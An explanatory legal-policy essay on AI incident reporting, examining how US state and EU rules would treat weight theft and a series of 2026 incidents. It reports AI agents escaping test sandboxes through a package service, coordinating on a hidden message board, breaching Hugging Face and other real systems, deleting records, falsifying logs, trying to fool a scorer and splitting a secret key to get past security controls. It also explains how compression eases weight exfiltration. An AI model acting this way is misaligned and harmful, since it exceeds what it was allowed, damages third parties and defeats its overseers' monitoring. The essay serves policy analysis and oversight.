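
In July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, two senior US officials described the distillation of American models as "stealing", according to Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*. Distillation does not fit the access clauses, because the original weights stay where they are and the rival's model has different ones. Transformer also notes that nobody knows how much of Kimi's ability came from distillation rather than its developers' own work.

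Under New York's first RAISE Act, a smaller model distilled from a frontier model was itself a frontier model if the computing cost exceeded $5 million. This kept a developer from avoiding the Act by selling a smaller version of its model. The clause on unauthorised use could also have applied when someone questioned a developer's model to distil it, if the developer's terms prohibited this and the resulting model increased the risk of critical harm. The developer would rarely have known whether the risk had increased, because it could not test a model it had never seen. California's definition of a frontier model has no separate provision for distilled models, so a distilled model counts only if its own training exceeds the computing threshold.

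Some cases fall between questioning a model and stealing from it. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) describes a flaw in OpenAI's compaction process, which shortens long conversations so that a model can continue them. The flaw reportedly let researchers at Xint move reasoning traces, the model's intermediate working, from one model to another. This could make distillation cheaper, because worked solutions teach a new model more than answers alone. OpenAI means to keep reasoning traces private, but they are not weights and are not enough to reproduce the model, so even the federal draft's wide definition would probably exclude them. A company could lose much of what makes its model valuable this way without having anything to report under an access clause.

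There is a reasonable case for leaving distillation out. It happens through the same interface that paying customers use, it can be hard to distinguish from heavy ordinary use, and the main damage is commercial. It becomes a safety matter when the copy has dangerous abilities and lacks the original's safeguards. At that point the useful information is what the copy can do, and the copy's owner can report that better than the developer whose model was copied.

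### Insiders and forbidden releases

A researcher whose job lets her load a model's weights for experiments might copy them to a personal drive because she is about to join a competitor. Her permissions allow her to open the files, so it is not obvious that her access is unauthorised.

The US Supreme Court faced a similar question in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant had looked up a licence plate in a police database for money. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access under the federal computer-crime statute, because he was entitled to use that database, whatever his reason. A court need not read California's Act the same way, but a developer could cite the case. The state's better argument is that she exfiltrated the weights, because her permission to use the files at work did not cover taking them home. The state would not have needed this argument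 under the older texts, because what she did is plainly misappropriation.

The EU Code has a similar weakness. Its definition of exfiltration refers to an "unauthorised actor", and the researcher was authorised until she misused her access. The Commission could reply that nobody authorised her to make that transfer. This reading suits the Code's purpose, because the Code would otherwise not cover the people best placed to steal a model.

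A deliberate release that the developer's own rules forbade is even harder to classify. Suppose a company's safety framework prohibits publishing the weights of any model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. Tests show that a new model could, and the company publishes the weights anyway.

If a junior engineer released the weights on his own, the release was unauthorised, though hardly inadvertent, and "misappropriation" would probably cover it. If the chief executive ordered it, nobody stole or misused anything, because the owner decided to give the weights away. Neither the six terms nor "exfiltration" clearly applies to that case. The control clause in SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act might have applied, if a court accepted that a rule has failed when the chief executive ignores it. California's present Act would probably treat the release as a violation but not as a reportable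 incident, as with other breaches of a published framework.

Whether the access clauses apply depends on whether the person who released the weights had authority to do so. This is strange, because the public gets the same dangerous model either way. To address that danger, a legislature would need to create a separate duty to report any release that breaks the developer's own safety rules.

### Why a theft is worth reporting before anyone is hurt

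A developer can close a stolen account that a stranger is using to access its model. But it cannot take back copied weights, and it has no filters or logs on the thief's machines. It also cannot stop the thief from making more copies, as the people who downloaded LLaMA did.

So a report can do the most good right after the theft. The police may still find the first copy before the thief passes it on. Officials can warn hospitals and power companies that somebody may soon have an unusually capable hacking tool, and other developers can check for the same weakness. If the law requires a report only after an injury, the report will come when these measures have lost most of their value.

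Theft is also getting more attractive and perhaps easier. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) argues that attackers have more reason to steal weights as models become more powerful and expensive, and examines how compression helps an attacker sneak them out of a data centre. A model with a trillion parameters stored at two bytes each takes up two terabytes. Sending it at ten megabytes a second takes about 56 hours, long enough for someone to notice. Compressing it to a tenth of that size cuts the time to less than six hours. A cap on outgoing traffic that is strict enough to protect the full file may therefore be too loose to protect the compressed one.

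The most detailed public study of the problem is RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues. It lists 38 ways of attacking a developer, from bribing staff to exploiting unknown software flaws, and sets out five security levels, ranging from one that should stop amateurs to one meant to withstand the most capable states. Its advice includes keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems and giving fewer people access to them.

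Officials could use RAND's levels to interpret a theft report. If an amateur stole the weights of a dangerous model, the developer's basic controls were probably poor. A foreign intelligence service, however, may have succeeded despite good controls. The state needs to know about both kinds of theft, but it should not presume that the developer was at fault in the second.

### Secrecy and the risk of helping attackers

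The main argument against early reporting is that reports could leak, a risk the trade groups raised about California's other filings. A theft report is especially sensitive because it could describe a security weakness the developer has not yet fixed. A leak may also warn the thief while he is still inside the network, when investigators may prefer to watch him for a week.

These are good reasons not to publish a report, but weaker reasons not to submit one to the state. The Future of Life Institute notes that members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have already agreed to exchange information about unauthorised access to frontier models, though it found it unclear how this works in detail. If companies can safely tell their competitors about a breach, it is hard to argue that they can't safely tell the state.

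The federal draft addresses the concern about secrecy with strong protections. Reports would be exempt from public-records laws, and neither courts nor regulators could use them against the developer that filed them, except to enforce the reporting duty. Officials could still act on a report to prevent harm, and a developer would remain liable for anything that others could prove from independent evidence. These protections should encourage frankness, but a state that learned of appalling security from a report could not use that report to punish the developer. The draft also weakens the secrecy of reports by requiring the Commerce Secretary to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs of each one, within 48 hours if it involves an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm.

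A legislature could reduce the remaining danger by splitting the report in two. The developer would first report only that someone has taken the weights, when it happened and what the model can do, which is enough for the authorities to prepare. It could describe the method once it has fixed the vulnerability. Under the federal draft, the first report would instead include any known attack vector and safeguard failure. California's "short and plain statement" would be about right for the first notice of a theft.

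## The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, agents running on two OpenAI models escaped from a test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They spent about two and a half days inside its systems. Nobody was hurt, and neither company has reported that model weights left OpenAI.

Two long accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI's technical report describes the test environment, the intrusion and the company's response. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines what the agents did and why. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep such models under control. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment,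 though they used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits. OpenAI set the scope of their investigation, which left out the warning signs during training and the company's handling of the incident. It could also remove confidential information from their text. Most of the public evidence about the administrative failures therefore comes from OpenAI.

### The test and its safeguards

In the test, ExploitGym, an agent tries to break into software that has a known weakness. OpenAI ran it without the classifiers that normally block hacking, to measure the models' full ability. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated environments with no direct route to the internet. They could install software only through an internal package service, OpenAI's own copy of JFrog's Artifactory.

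An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage. It was about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, with fewer safeguards than the version customers use.

Some of the tasks were probably impossible. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other were among these 198. An agent that had been trained not to give up and had no legitimate way to succeed started looking for other ways.

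### Warnings from May to July

The first signs came during training, on 8 May, when an agent that needed a file from the internet tried to get it through the package service and failed. On 12 May another agent left a note in the service, asking whether anyone had a file it was missing. Other agents found such notes and began to reply, turning the service into a message board. On 26 May agents reached the internet through the service. Around that time an internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access, but OpenAI describes no response.

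On 26 June, agents taking the ExploitGym test gained administrator rights over the package service. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day. Responders traced the activity to the test and saw that agents were using the service to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

The agents' traffic caused the service to fail late on 4 July. The next day responders discovered the administrator-level compromise, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI rebuilt the service, closed the vulnerability it had found and told JFrog. It restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, although the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand that the agents were communicating. Agents were back on the internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July.

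### The intrusion and its discovery

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on the test that week. According to Wijk and colleagues, about 1,200 of them found a new message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed on the internet and entered the company's production systems on 11 July. In less than 13 hours, they went from running commands in one part of those systems to having administrator-level access across several clusters of machines. They also downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July and found that the only customer content the agents had opened was five datasets apparently connected with hacking tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue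 AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, but Wijk and colleagues say the agents attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how the automated scorer worked. The agents had worked out within hours how to produce the answers the test required, but believed the scorer would check how they had obtained them. The difference in motive matters for the legal analysis because studying how to fool a scorer is closer to deception than cheating by stealing answers is.

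Hugging Face noticed the attack first and cut off the agents' access on 13 July, according to Dubach. It announced the breach on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing whose agents were responsible (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its own data.

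Two days later, OpenAI's monitoring flagged a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own infrastructure. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face recognised the credentials on 20 July, and OpenAI publicly disclosed the breach the next day. The disclosure came thirteen days after the agents reached the internet and eight days after Hugging Face shut them out.

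### Which controls failed

| Control | Type | What happened | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation from the internet | Technical | Agents got out through the package service in May and again in July | Defeated |
| Isolation of agents from each other | Technical | Every agent used a service that does not keep its users apart | Bad design |
| Credentials | Technical | Many agents shared one login until early July, and some turned it into administrator access | Bad design, then defeated |
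| Monitoring of agents' reasoning | Technical | OpenAI had concentrated on its coding agents, not on research runs | Largely absent |
| Security alerts | Technical | They worked on 27 June and 5 July but did not reveal the attack on Hugging Face | Bad design |
| Escalation | Administrative | Staff saw internet access in May and let a suspicious run continue in June | Bad design or not operated |
| Supervision of the restart | Administrative | Testing resumed two days after responders found the compromise | Bad design |

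The classification is partly a matter of judgement. OpenAI has not published the escalation rule that applied in June, so an outsider cannot tell whether the on-call staff broke an adequate rule or the rule itself was inadequate. The company's remedies suggest the rule was inadequate. OpenAI is only now defining which kinds of model behaviour staff must escalate. It also now expects staff to pause a run if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm, whereas in June the run continued unless somebody saw a reason to stop it.

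The July isolation failure looks different from the one in May. The agents used flaws that nobody at OpenAI or JFrog knew about, and even a well-designed control can fail because of an unknown flaw. But OpenAI had already seen agents break through the same service. It fixed the flaw it knew about and kept relying on the service as the isolation boundary.

The decision to run without classifiers was an administrative one. The table omits it because it was deliberate and had a good reason. A developer cannot measure how well a model hacks if a filter stops it from hacking. But the decision meant that containment depended almost entirely on isolation. In preliminary experiments after the breach, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its products can make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding infrastructure. It also says that its new monitoring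 of agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Both claims are plausible, but OpenAI is judging its own safeguards in hindsight, and Wijk and colleagues did not check either claim.

### The case under SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act

Neither SB 1047 nor New York's first RAISE Act was in force in July 2026. Both would probably have required a report, assuming the models were above the computing thresholds.

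The breach fits two items in SB 1047's list. The agents acted autonomously "other than at the request of a user", since OpenAI had asked them to break into test software, not into a company. Technical controls also failed critically on either reading of "critical", because the isolation stopped working altogether and no second safeguard contained the agents. The items on escaped weights and unauthorised use do not apply.

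The incident also had to "demonstrably" increase the risk of a critical harm, such as a cyberattack that does $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure. The bill set no minimum increase. Hundreds of skilled hacking agents were loose on the internet for days without OpenAI's knowledge, which surely raised the risk a little, even if, as OpenAI could have argued, the agents were trying to get a test score and Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure.

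New York's first Act required demonstrable evidence of an increased risk, and OpenAI has published some. It calls the breach "the first known case of an automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization". The breach also closely matches one of the two ways critical harm can arise under the Act, which is criminal conduct by a model without meaningful human intervention. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* notes that a foreign state's hackers who did the same would probably have violated the federal computer-crime statute. OpenAI's best defence would have been that the harm was too small, because nothing the agents did came near 100 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

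Under both texts, a developer had 72 hours to report an incident once it reasonably believed one had occurred. OpenAI's responders opened a security incident on the evening of 5 July, when they found that agents under test had taken over an internal service. If the takeover was a reportable control failure, the report was due on 8 July, three days before the agents entered Hugging Face.

OpenAI could fairly have argued that the risk condition was not met, because on 5 July the damage was confined to its own test environment and the company had fixed the flaw. That argument would have been weaker if the responders had known what their colleagues saw in May. Even with a report, a state office would have been unlikely to stop the tests within three days. But to write the report, somebody would have had to explain what the agents were doing with administrator rights, and the message board might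 have come up.

### The present state definition

In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) applied the definition shared by California, New York and Illinois to the breach. Their answer to whether the state laws required a report was "arguably 'no'". They wrote for the Institute for Law and AI in July, when only California's law was in force and little about the agents' behaviour was public.

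Three of the four items do not apply because they require harm that did not occur. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena thought deception was possible but unproven. The agents had bypassed restrictions and used stolen information, which could suggest deception, but they may simply have used every available means to solve the task. Nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide their actions.

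Wijk and colleagues supplied some of that evidence a month later. They found that agents extensively researched how to alter or delete the records of their own work. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, agents had falsified some part of the record, always on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two findings may concern different records, but either way the agents tried to create a false impression.

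It is less clear that the agents were deceiving the developer to subvert its *controls or monitoring*. OpenAI says there was little evidence that the agents tried to mislead human reviewers, as opposed to the automated scorer. A scorer measures how well a model performs, so it is not obviously a safeguard. The state could reply that the agents expected the scorer to catch cheating, and that catching cheating is a form of monitoring. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, however, OpenAI had never built the check that the agents were trying to fool. A failed attempt can count, but a court might not count an attempt against a control that did not exist.

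The state also has an argument that does not depend on the scorer. Agents presented forged credentials to the package service to gain administrator rights. A forged credential is a false claim about identity, and access permissions are certainly a control. OpenAI would answer that this reading would count almost every computer intrusion as deception, which is probably broader than the legislature intended.

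The exclusion for evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior" should not have exempted OpenAI. ExploitGym, the evaluation OpenAI was running, tests hacking skill. Arnold and Llerena see no sign that OpenAI designed it to elicit deception, let alone an attack on a real company. KQED's report that the law expressly excludes this kind of test therefore reads the exclusion too broadly.

They consider the last element the hardest to satisfy, because the deception must demonstrate a *materially* increased catastrophic risk. Most improvements in a model's abilities increase risk somewhat, and a breach with limited financial damage and no injuries falls far short of 50 casualties. The August findings strengthen the state's case by showing that hundreds of agents can coordinate for days, but not enough to satisfy this element.

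California officials also said the breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). They are probably right on the law's text, although the dispute over deception is closer than it looked in July. Senator Wiener told KQED in July that the law was still strong, but by September he was saying that Newsom should have accepted the original draft.

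A duty to report would also have produced little information. Arnold and Llerena point out that the state laws require hardly more than a date and a brief summary, and OpenAI's public statement of 21 July already went further. They wanted the company to say whether it had seen similar incidents before. OpenAI voluntarily disclosed in August that it had seen them for ten weeks, but none of the four items in a California report would have required it to disclose this.

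### Why European law may have covered it

The European rules fit the incident better. The Code of Practice sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, which include cyberattacks. The deadline ran from 20 July, when OpenAI learned of its models' involvement, so the initial report was due by 25 July. European officials say OpenAI told them before it went public on 21 July.

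It is harder to say whether the AI Act covers models that a company has only tested. Bastians and Herbosch argue that the roles of the two models suggest one way this breach could be reportable and a future one not.

GPT-5.6 Sol was a commercial product, and the Code generally treats a model's versions together, including those with fewer safeguards. One of its agents ran code on a Hugging Face production system, and another copied private data. The research model did far more, but OpenAI never meant to sell it. On the narrow reading of the Act, OpenAI's duty to the AI Office would therefore depend on GPT-5.6 Sol's smaller part in the breach. If OpenAI had tested only the research model that week, Hugging Face would have suffered much the same attack, and OpenAI could have argued that it had no such duty.

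Something close to this happened on 19 July, when agents running on a different internal model, also not meant for release, used material left over from the earlier attack to regain administrator access to OpenAI's own systems. That run seems to have involved no commercial model, so it would fall outside Article 55 under the narrow reading. Even under the broad reading, OpenAI could argue that the breach was not serious because it stayed mostly inside the company.

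### Loss of control or failed containment

People who have studied the breach disagree about what it shows. One outside investigator, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it "a major warning shot" and possibly the last. Researchers told Axios that better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026). They think the main problem is what the agents were disposed to do. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents recognised the attack was outside their assigned task and joined it anyway.

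Others see a badly run test. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, takes this view in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November. He dismisses "science fiction fantasies" of rogue AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he alleges, OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew to be dangerous. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

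OpenAI accepts part of both views. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded the breach was as much a failure of alignment (getting a model to pursue what its developer intends) as of security. But OpenAI also describes the episode as an outlier that required impossible tasks, great persistence and messages from other agents.

The evidence that containment failed is overwhelming. It is also fair to call the breach a loss of control in the ordinary sense, because OpenAI could not stop an attack it did not know about. It is unclear how far the agents' behaviour would carry over to other settings. The agents had instructions to hack, no filters and, in many cases, no honest way to succeed, so the breach is weak evidence of how a model would behave when answering a customer's questions. It is much stronger evidence of how the next unreleased model would behave if a developer tested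 it in this way.

A law that makes control failure reportable can leave open whether the agents were scheming, confused or just thorough. OpenAI's responders needed only their own logs to establish that the sandbox was supposed to keep agents off the internet and had not done so. The developer would still have to judge whether the failure was critical and whether it increased the risk. People would argue about those judgments, but the judgments depend on what the agents could reach and what they could do there.

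The deception item requires the developer to decide what the agents were trying to do, and to whom, which takes time. California allows 15 days from discovery, so a report would have been due on 4 August. By then the outside investigators had made only the first of their three visits. They ended up with about 1,300 very long transcripts and had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their findings appeared 37 days after OpenAI made the connection to Hugging Face. Arnold and Llerena object to such conditions because a report is meant to produce this information, and a law defeats that purpose if the developer needs the information to know whether to report. They would keep deception and loss of control as sufficient but not necessary grounds for a report, and would add events that reveal a failure of safety or security.

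A control trigger that is too broad would produce too many reports. OpenAI says that agents routinely look for unintended shortcuts, and it has reviewed millions of training and test runs for such behaviour. If every attempt to get round a restriction were reportable, the note that an agent left on 12 May would have gone to the state along with thousands of others. The word "critical" would have to exclude the note but include the administrator account of 26 June. That distinction is fairly easy to make in this case, though it was harder for the staff on call at the time.

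### Subpoenas and California's lawsuit

State and federal officials began investigating within weeks, mostly under laws unrelated to AI incident reporting. In August Alabama issued a subpoena over what it called OpenAI's "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards", according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Alabama also belongs to an Iowa-led coalition of 15 states that has asked OpenAI for information. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes the model as one that OpenAI "released". That is wrong about the research model, and the European duty may depend on whether a model has been released. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in September, according to Kapko's *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (2026).

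California announced a formal investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of that month. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) extends the inquiry to other cybersecurity incidents and states that developers are responsible for preventing attacks during testing as well as after release. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating the whole industry, according to Singh's *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*.

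On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the suit claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about the safety of its testing and letting agents enter other people's systems. It also claims that the testing is a public nuisance. The state wants a court order changing how OpenAI works, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. As summarised in the article, neither claim accuses OpenAI of failing to file an incident report.

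Yet part of the complaint is in tension with the state's view that the breach was not reportable. It alleges that OpenAI's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior", as quoted in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If Bonta can prove this of the July agents, he will have most of what he needs to show that they deceived their developer to subvert its monitoring. He would still have to show a material increase in catastrophic risk.

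According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. The company pointed to the technical reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. By mid-November no court had ruled on the allegations.

The complaint also says OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though it had made only 27 of these incidents public. Not all of the incidents were successful attacks, and some may have been trivial. But if the figures are right, California learned of more than 50 of the incidents only because its Attorney General was already investigating.

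## Other incidents of 2026 and the proposals that followed

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach on 21 July, Anthropic searched its records and found that its models had broken into outside organisations too. Over the next few months both companies disclosed more incidents, most of them smaller. Several are harder to classify than the Hugging Face breach, because a contractor had built the test environment, or nobody noticed the failure for months, or it did almost no damage. The incidents also led to a series of proposals for wider reporting.

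### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

On 30 July Anthropic announced that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet (Fortune, 2026). In three incidents its model, Claude, had entered an outside organisation's real systems. McKerchar (2026), writing for the security company Sophos, dates the earliest of the three to April. In August, while gathering transcripts for an independent investigation by METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that it had missed in its first search.

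All four happened during hacking exercises in which Claude had to break into a target machine and retrieve secret information. Claude's instructions said that it had no internet access, but the connection was open. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) names the company Irregular as Anthropic's evaluation partner and attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two.

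In its later assessment, Anthropic says that Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security vendor's database. Anthropic also says that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

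Irregular, the contractor, built the environments. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic acknowledges that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, and says it needed, among other things, a process for checking that a sandbox is sealed. There were therefore two control failures. The technical control did not work as designed, and the administrative control that should have caught the mistake was absent. Anthropic was responsible for the missing administrative control, whoever caused the technical failure.

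SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act did not specify whose controls had to fail, so a developer could not have avoided a report by blaming its contractor. The current state laws also place the reporting duty on the developer. But the contractor may learn of the failure first, and it has no duty to tell the state. The laws don't settle whether a developer has "discovered" something that only its contractor knows. A developer can fix this by contract, and Anthropic now sets requirements for partners that run its unreleased models without the usual safeguards against hacking.

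*OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta disclosed a similar breakout within days of OpenAI. Meta and Google both had such incidents through a shared contractor. One contractor's mistake can create the same flaw in several developers' tests, and each developer will see only its own part. A state office that received all the reports could spot the common cause, but only if the reports named the contractor and the failed control, neither of which is among California's four required items.

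In another case, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Mythos 5 and found that it had invented identities, contacted real people and tried to insert malicious code into a widely used open-source project, according to TRT Haber's *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu*. If the duty to report depended on whose control had failed, Anthropic could say that it had not run the test. A simpler rule would require the model's developer to report an incident as soon as it knows of it.

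None of Anthropic's four incidents is known to have injured anyone, so the state laws could cover them only through the item on deceiving the developer. Anthropic found no sign that Claude had tried to conceal its actions or evade oversight. But Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it was on the real internet. When Anthropic later ran new monitors on the transcript, they missed the attack because this reasoning led them to treat it as having no real consequences. A model can apparently mislead a monitor without clearly intending to, and the deception item would probably not cover that.

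Anthropic also changed its explanation of the cause. In July it called the incidents closer to operational failures, because Claude seemed to believe that its targets were simulated. After more analysis, it blamed the models' biased reasoning and reckless willingness to continue. The later explanation is more credible because Anthropic tested it, for example by rerunning Mythos 5 with clearer evidence that the targets were real. The model still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. The open connection was a control failure under either explanation, but a reporting duty that depended on what the model believed could have led to the wrong decision in July about whether to report.

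### When the clock starts

In July, an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide during testing. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that Anthropic detected the incident in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised the delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting it. TRT Haber accuses the company of hiding the incident for more than two months, but by Hoefer's dates Anthropic was unaware of it for most of that time.

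California's reporting period starts at discovery, so it would have started in late September. If the law had covered the incident, Anthropic could have met the 15-day deadline, though it might have missed New York's 72-hour deadline. It made little difference to the police whether the company was late in discovering the incident or in reporting it.

The same question arises over OpenAI's access to an Australian Medicare portal in June, which the company reported to the government in September. If OpenAI noticed the access at once, it waited about three months to report it. If it noticed only in September, it may have reported promptly, but its monitoring was at fault.

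New York's "reasonable belief" test helps less here than it might seem to. Anthropic had transcripts containing the facts of its January incident from the start, but a company has not learned a fact, in the ordinary sense, if nobody has read the file it is in. The reporting deadline would therefore never start for a developer that kept all its transcripts but did not read them.

A legislature could address this by setting a second deadline for detecting incidents, such as requiring developers to review the records of dangerous tests within 30 days. Such a review might have found the January incident before the one in April. It could still miss incidents, since Anthropic's first search missed the January transcripts even though the company was looking for exactly this kind of case.

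### How small a failure should count

Another Anthropic model was assigned to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it. The model filed 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and 19 in August, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. The department processed none of them and said its systems were not compromised. Anthropic itself reported the matter to the government and disclosed it publicly in October.

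This was a control failure because the model was supposed to stay in a practice environment and nothing kept it there. But the half-finished visa applications did no serious damage and did not plausibly raise the risk of mass casualties, so SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act would almost certainly not have required a report.

The best reason to record the incident anyway is that it resembles the hacking cases. In both, a model in a test reached the real internet and carried on with its task. The consequences differed mainly because one task was to break into a computer and the other was to fill in a form. If someone had noticed and investigated the single application in May, Anthropic might have prevented the 19 in August.

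OpenAI had already had to decide how minor a failure it should disclose. The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026) reports that the company's agents hijacked a dormant German wiki site in the spring. OpenAI knew about the hijacking but did not disclose it, and later said that it wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour already reported. In September, OpenAI began publishing regular reports on misbehaviour by its models, starting with six cases. It warned that they don't show how often such behaviour occurs.

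ITWeb describes two more disclosures. OpenAI's agents uploaded users' images to outside platforms in 53 cases. In a separate incident, an agent published a secret access key on the code-sharing site GitHub, splitting the key into pieces to get past security controls. A count and a short explanation may be enough for most of the uploads. The access key incident warrants its own report even if nobody misused the key, because the agent disguised its actions to defeat a safeguard.

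### Testing triggers on past incidents

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) tests a set of triggers on ten incidents, varying the facts to see when the result changes. Its eight criteria sort incidents into those that need international coordination ("escalate"), those that call for support or shared information ("alert") and those that need no international response ("discard"). Help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of model weights and loss of control all trigger immediate escalation, whether or not harm has followed. This rule is modelled on the World Health Organization's requirement that countries report any case of smallpox.

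Five of the incidents were classified as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard". The near-miss criterion worked in the case of an AI agent platform that had exposed its database. It produced an alert because an attacker could have done severe damage, although the actual harm was low.

The paper's most useful criticism of existing law concerns harm that the developer cannot see, such as a thief's use of stolen weights. Gomez and colleagues would require escalation before harm occurs when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the danger and the result. Theft of weights often meets all three criteria, which supports the case against California's harm condition.

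They also criticise California and the EU for assessing incidents one at a time. Their framework groups incidents that have the same root cause and occur within a set period. The 20 visa applications would then count as one recurring failure, and it would be easier to connect mistakes that several developers inherited from one contractor.

The evidence is fairly weak because Gomez and colleagues chose the incidents and assessed their own framework, which they designed for international responses rather than reports to a state. Their summary of SB 53 wrongly adds property damage to the harms that make a theft of model weights reportable. The framework also excluded an alleged ricin plot that they classed as a near miss, which suggests that near misses are hard to define even for people trying to include them.

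### GovAI's and OpenAI's proposals

Researchers, companies and officials proposed several ways to widen reporting between June and October 2026.

| Proposal | Is a failed control reportable if nobody is harmed? | To whom? | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI brief, 18 September | Yes, if it amounts to a near miss | Authorities under state and EU rules | No |
| OpenAI's request on SB 53, 21 August | Unclear; it asks for monitoring of conduct that could compromise a third party | Not specified | No |
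| Super Intelligence Force's demand, October | Apparently, if it counts as an "incident" | Federal officials | Officials call it a duty but have named no sanction |
| Federal incident practices, October | Yes, if an agent's uninstructed actions compromised the control; also near misses | NIST, NSA and CISA | No |
| AI Incident Reporting Act, June | In several cases, such as evasion of oversight | Secretary of Commerce | Only if enacted |
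| FRONTIER Act, July | Probably only in narrow cases | Federal government | Only if enacted |

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by Zaheed Kara for a research organisation on AI governance, makes seven recommendations:

- include near misses in mandatory reporting;
- include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use;
- require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
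- require more reliable ways of tracing an agent to its developer;
- specify which data developers must preserve;
- encourage early, candid reports by piloting safe harbours, which protect companies that report from some of the consequences;
- require developers to plan repairs, check that they make them, and share the lessons across the industry.

The first two recommendations would have the largest effect on what developers must report. Together they would cover most of the incidents described here, though whether they covered the visa applications would depend on how a law defined a near miss. The recommendation on tracing addresses the problem Hugging Face had when it reported its breach to law enforcement without knowing whose agents were responsible. Without the recommendation on data, a developer could satisfy a broad reporting duty by keeping too few records to discover any incidents.

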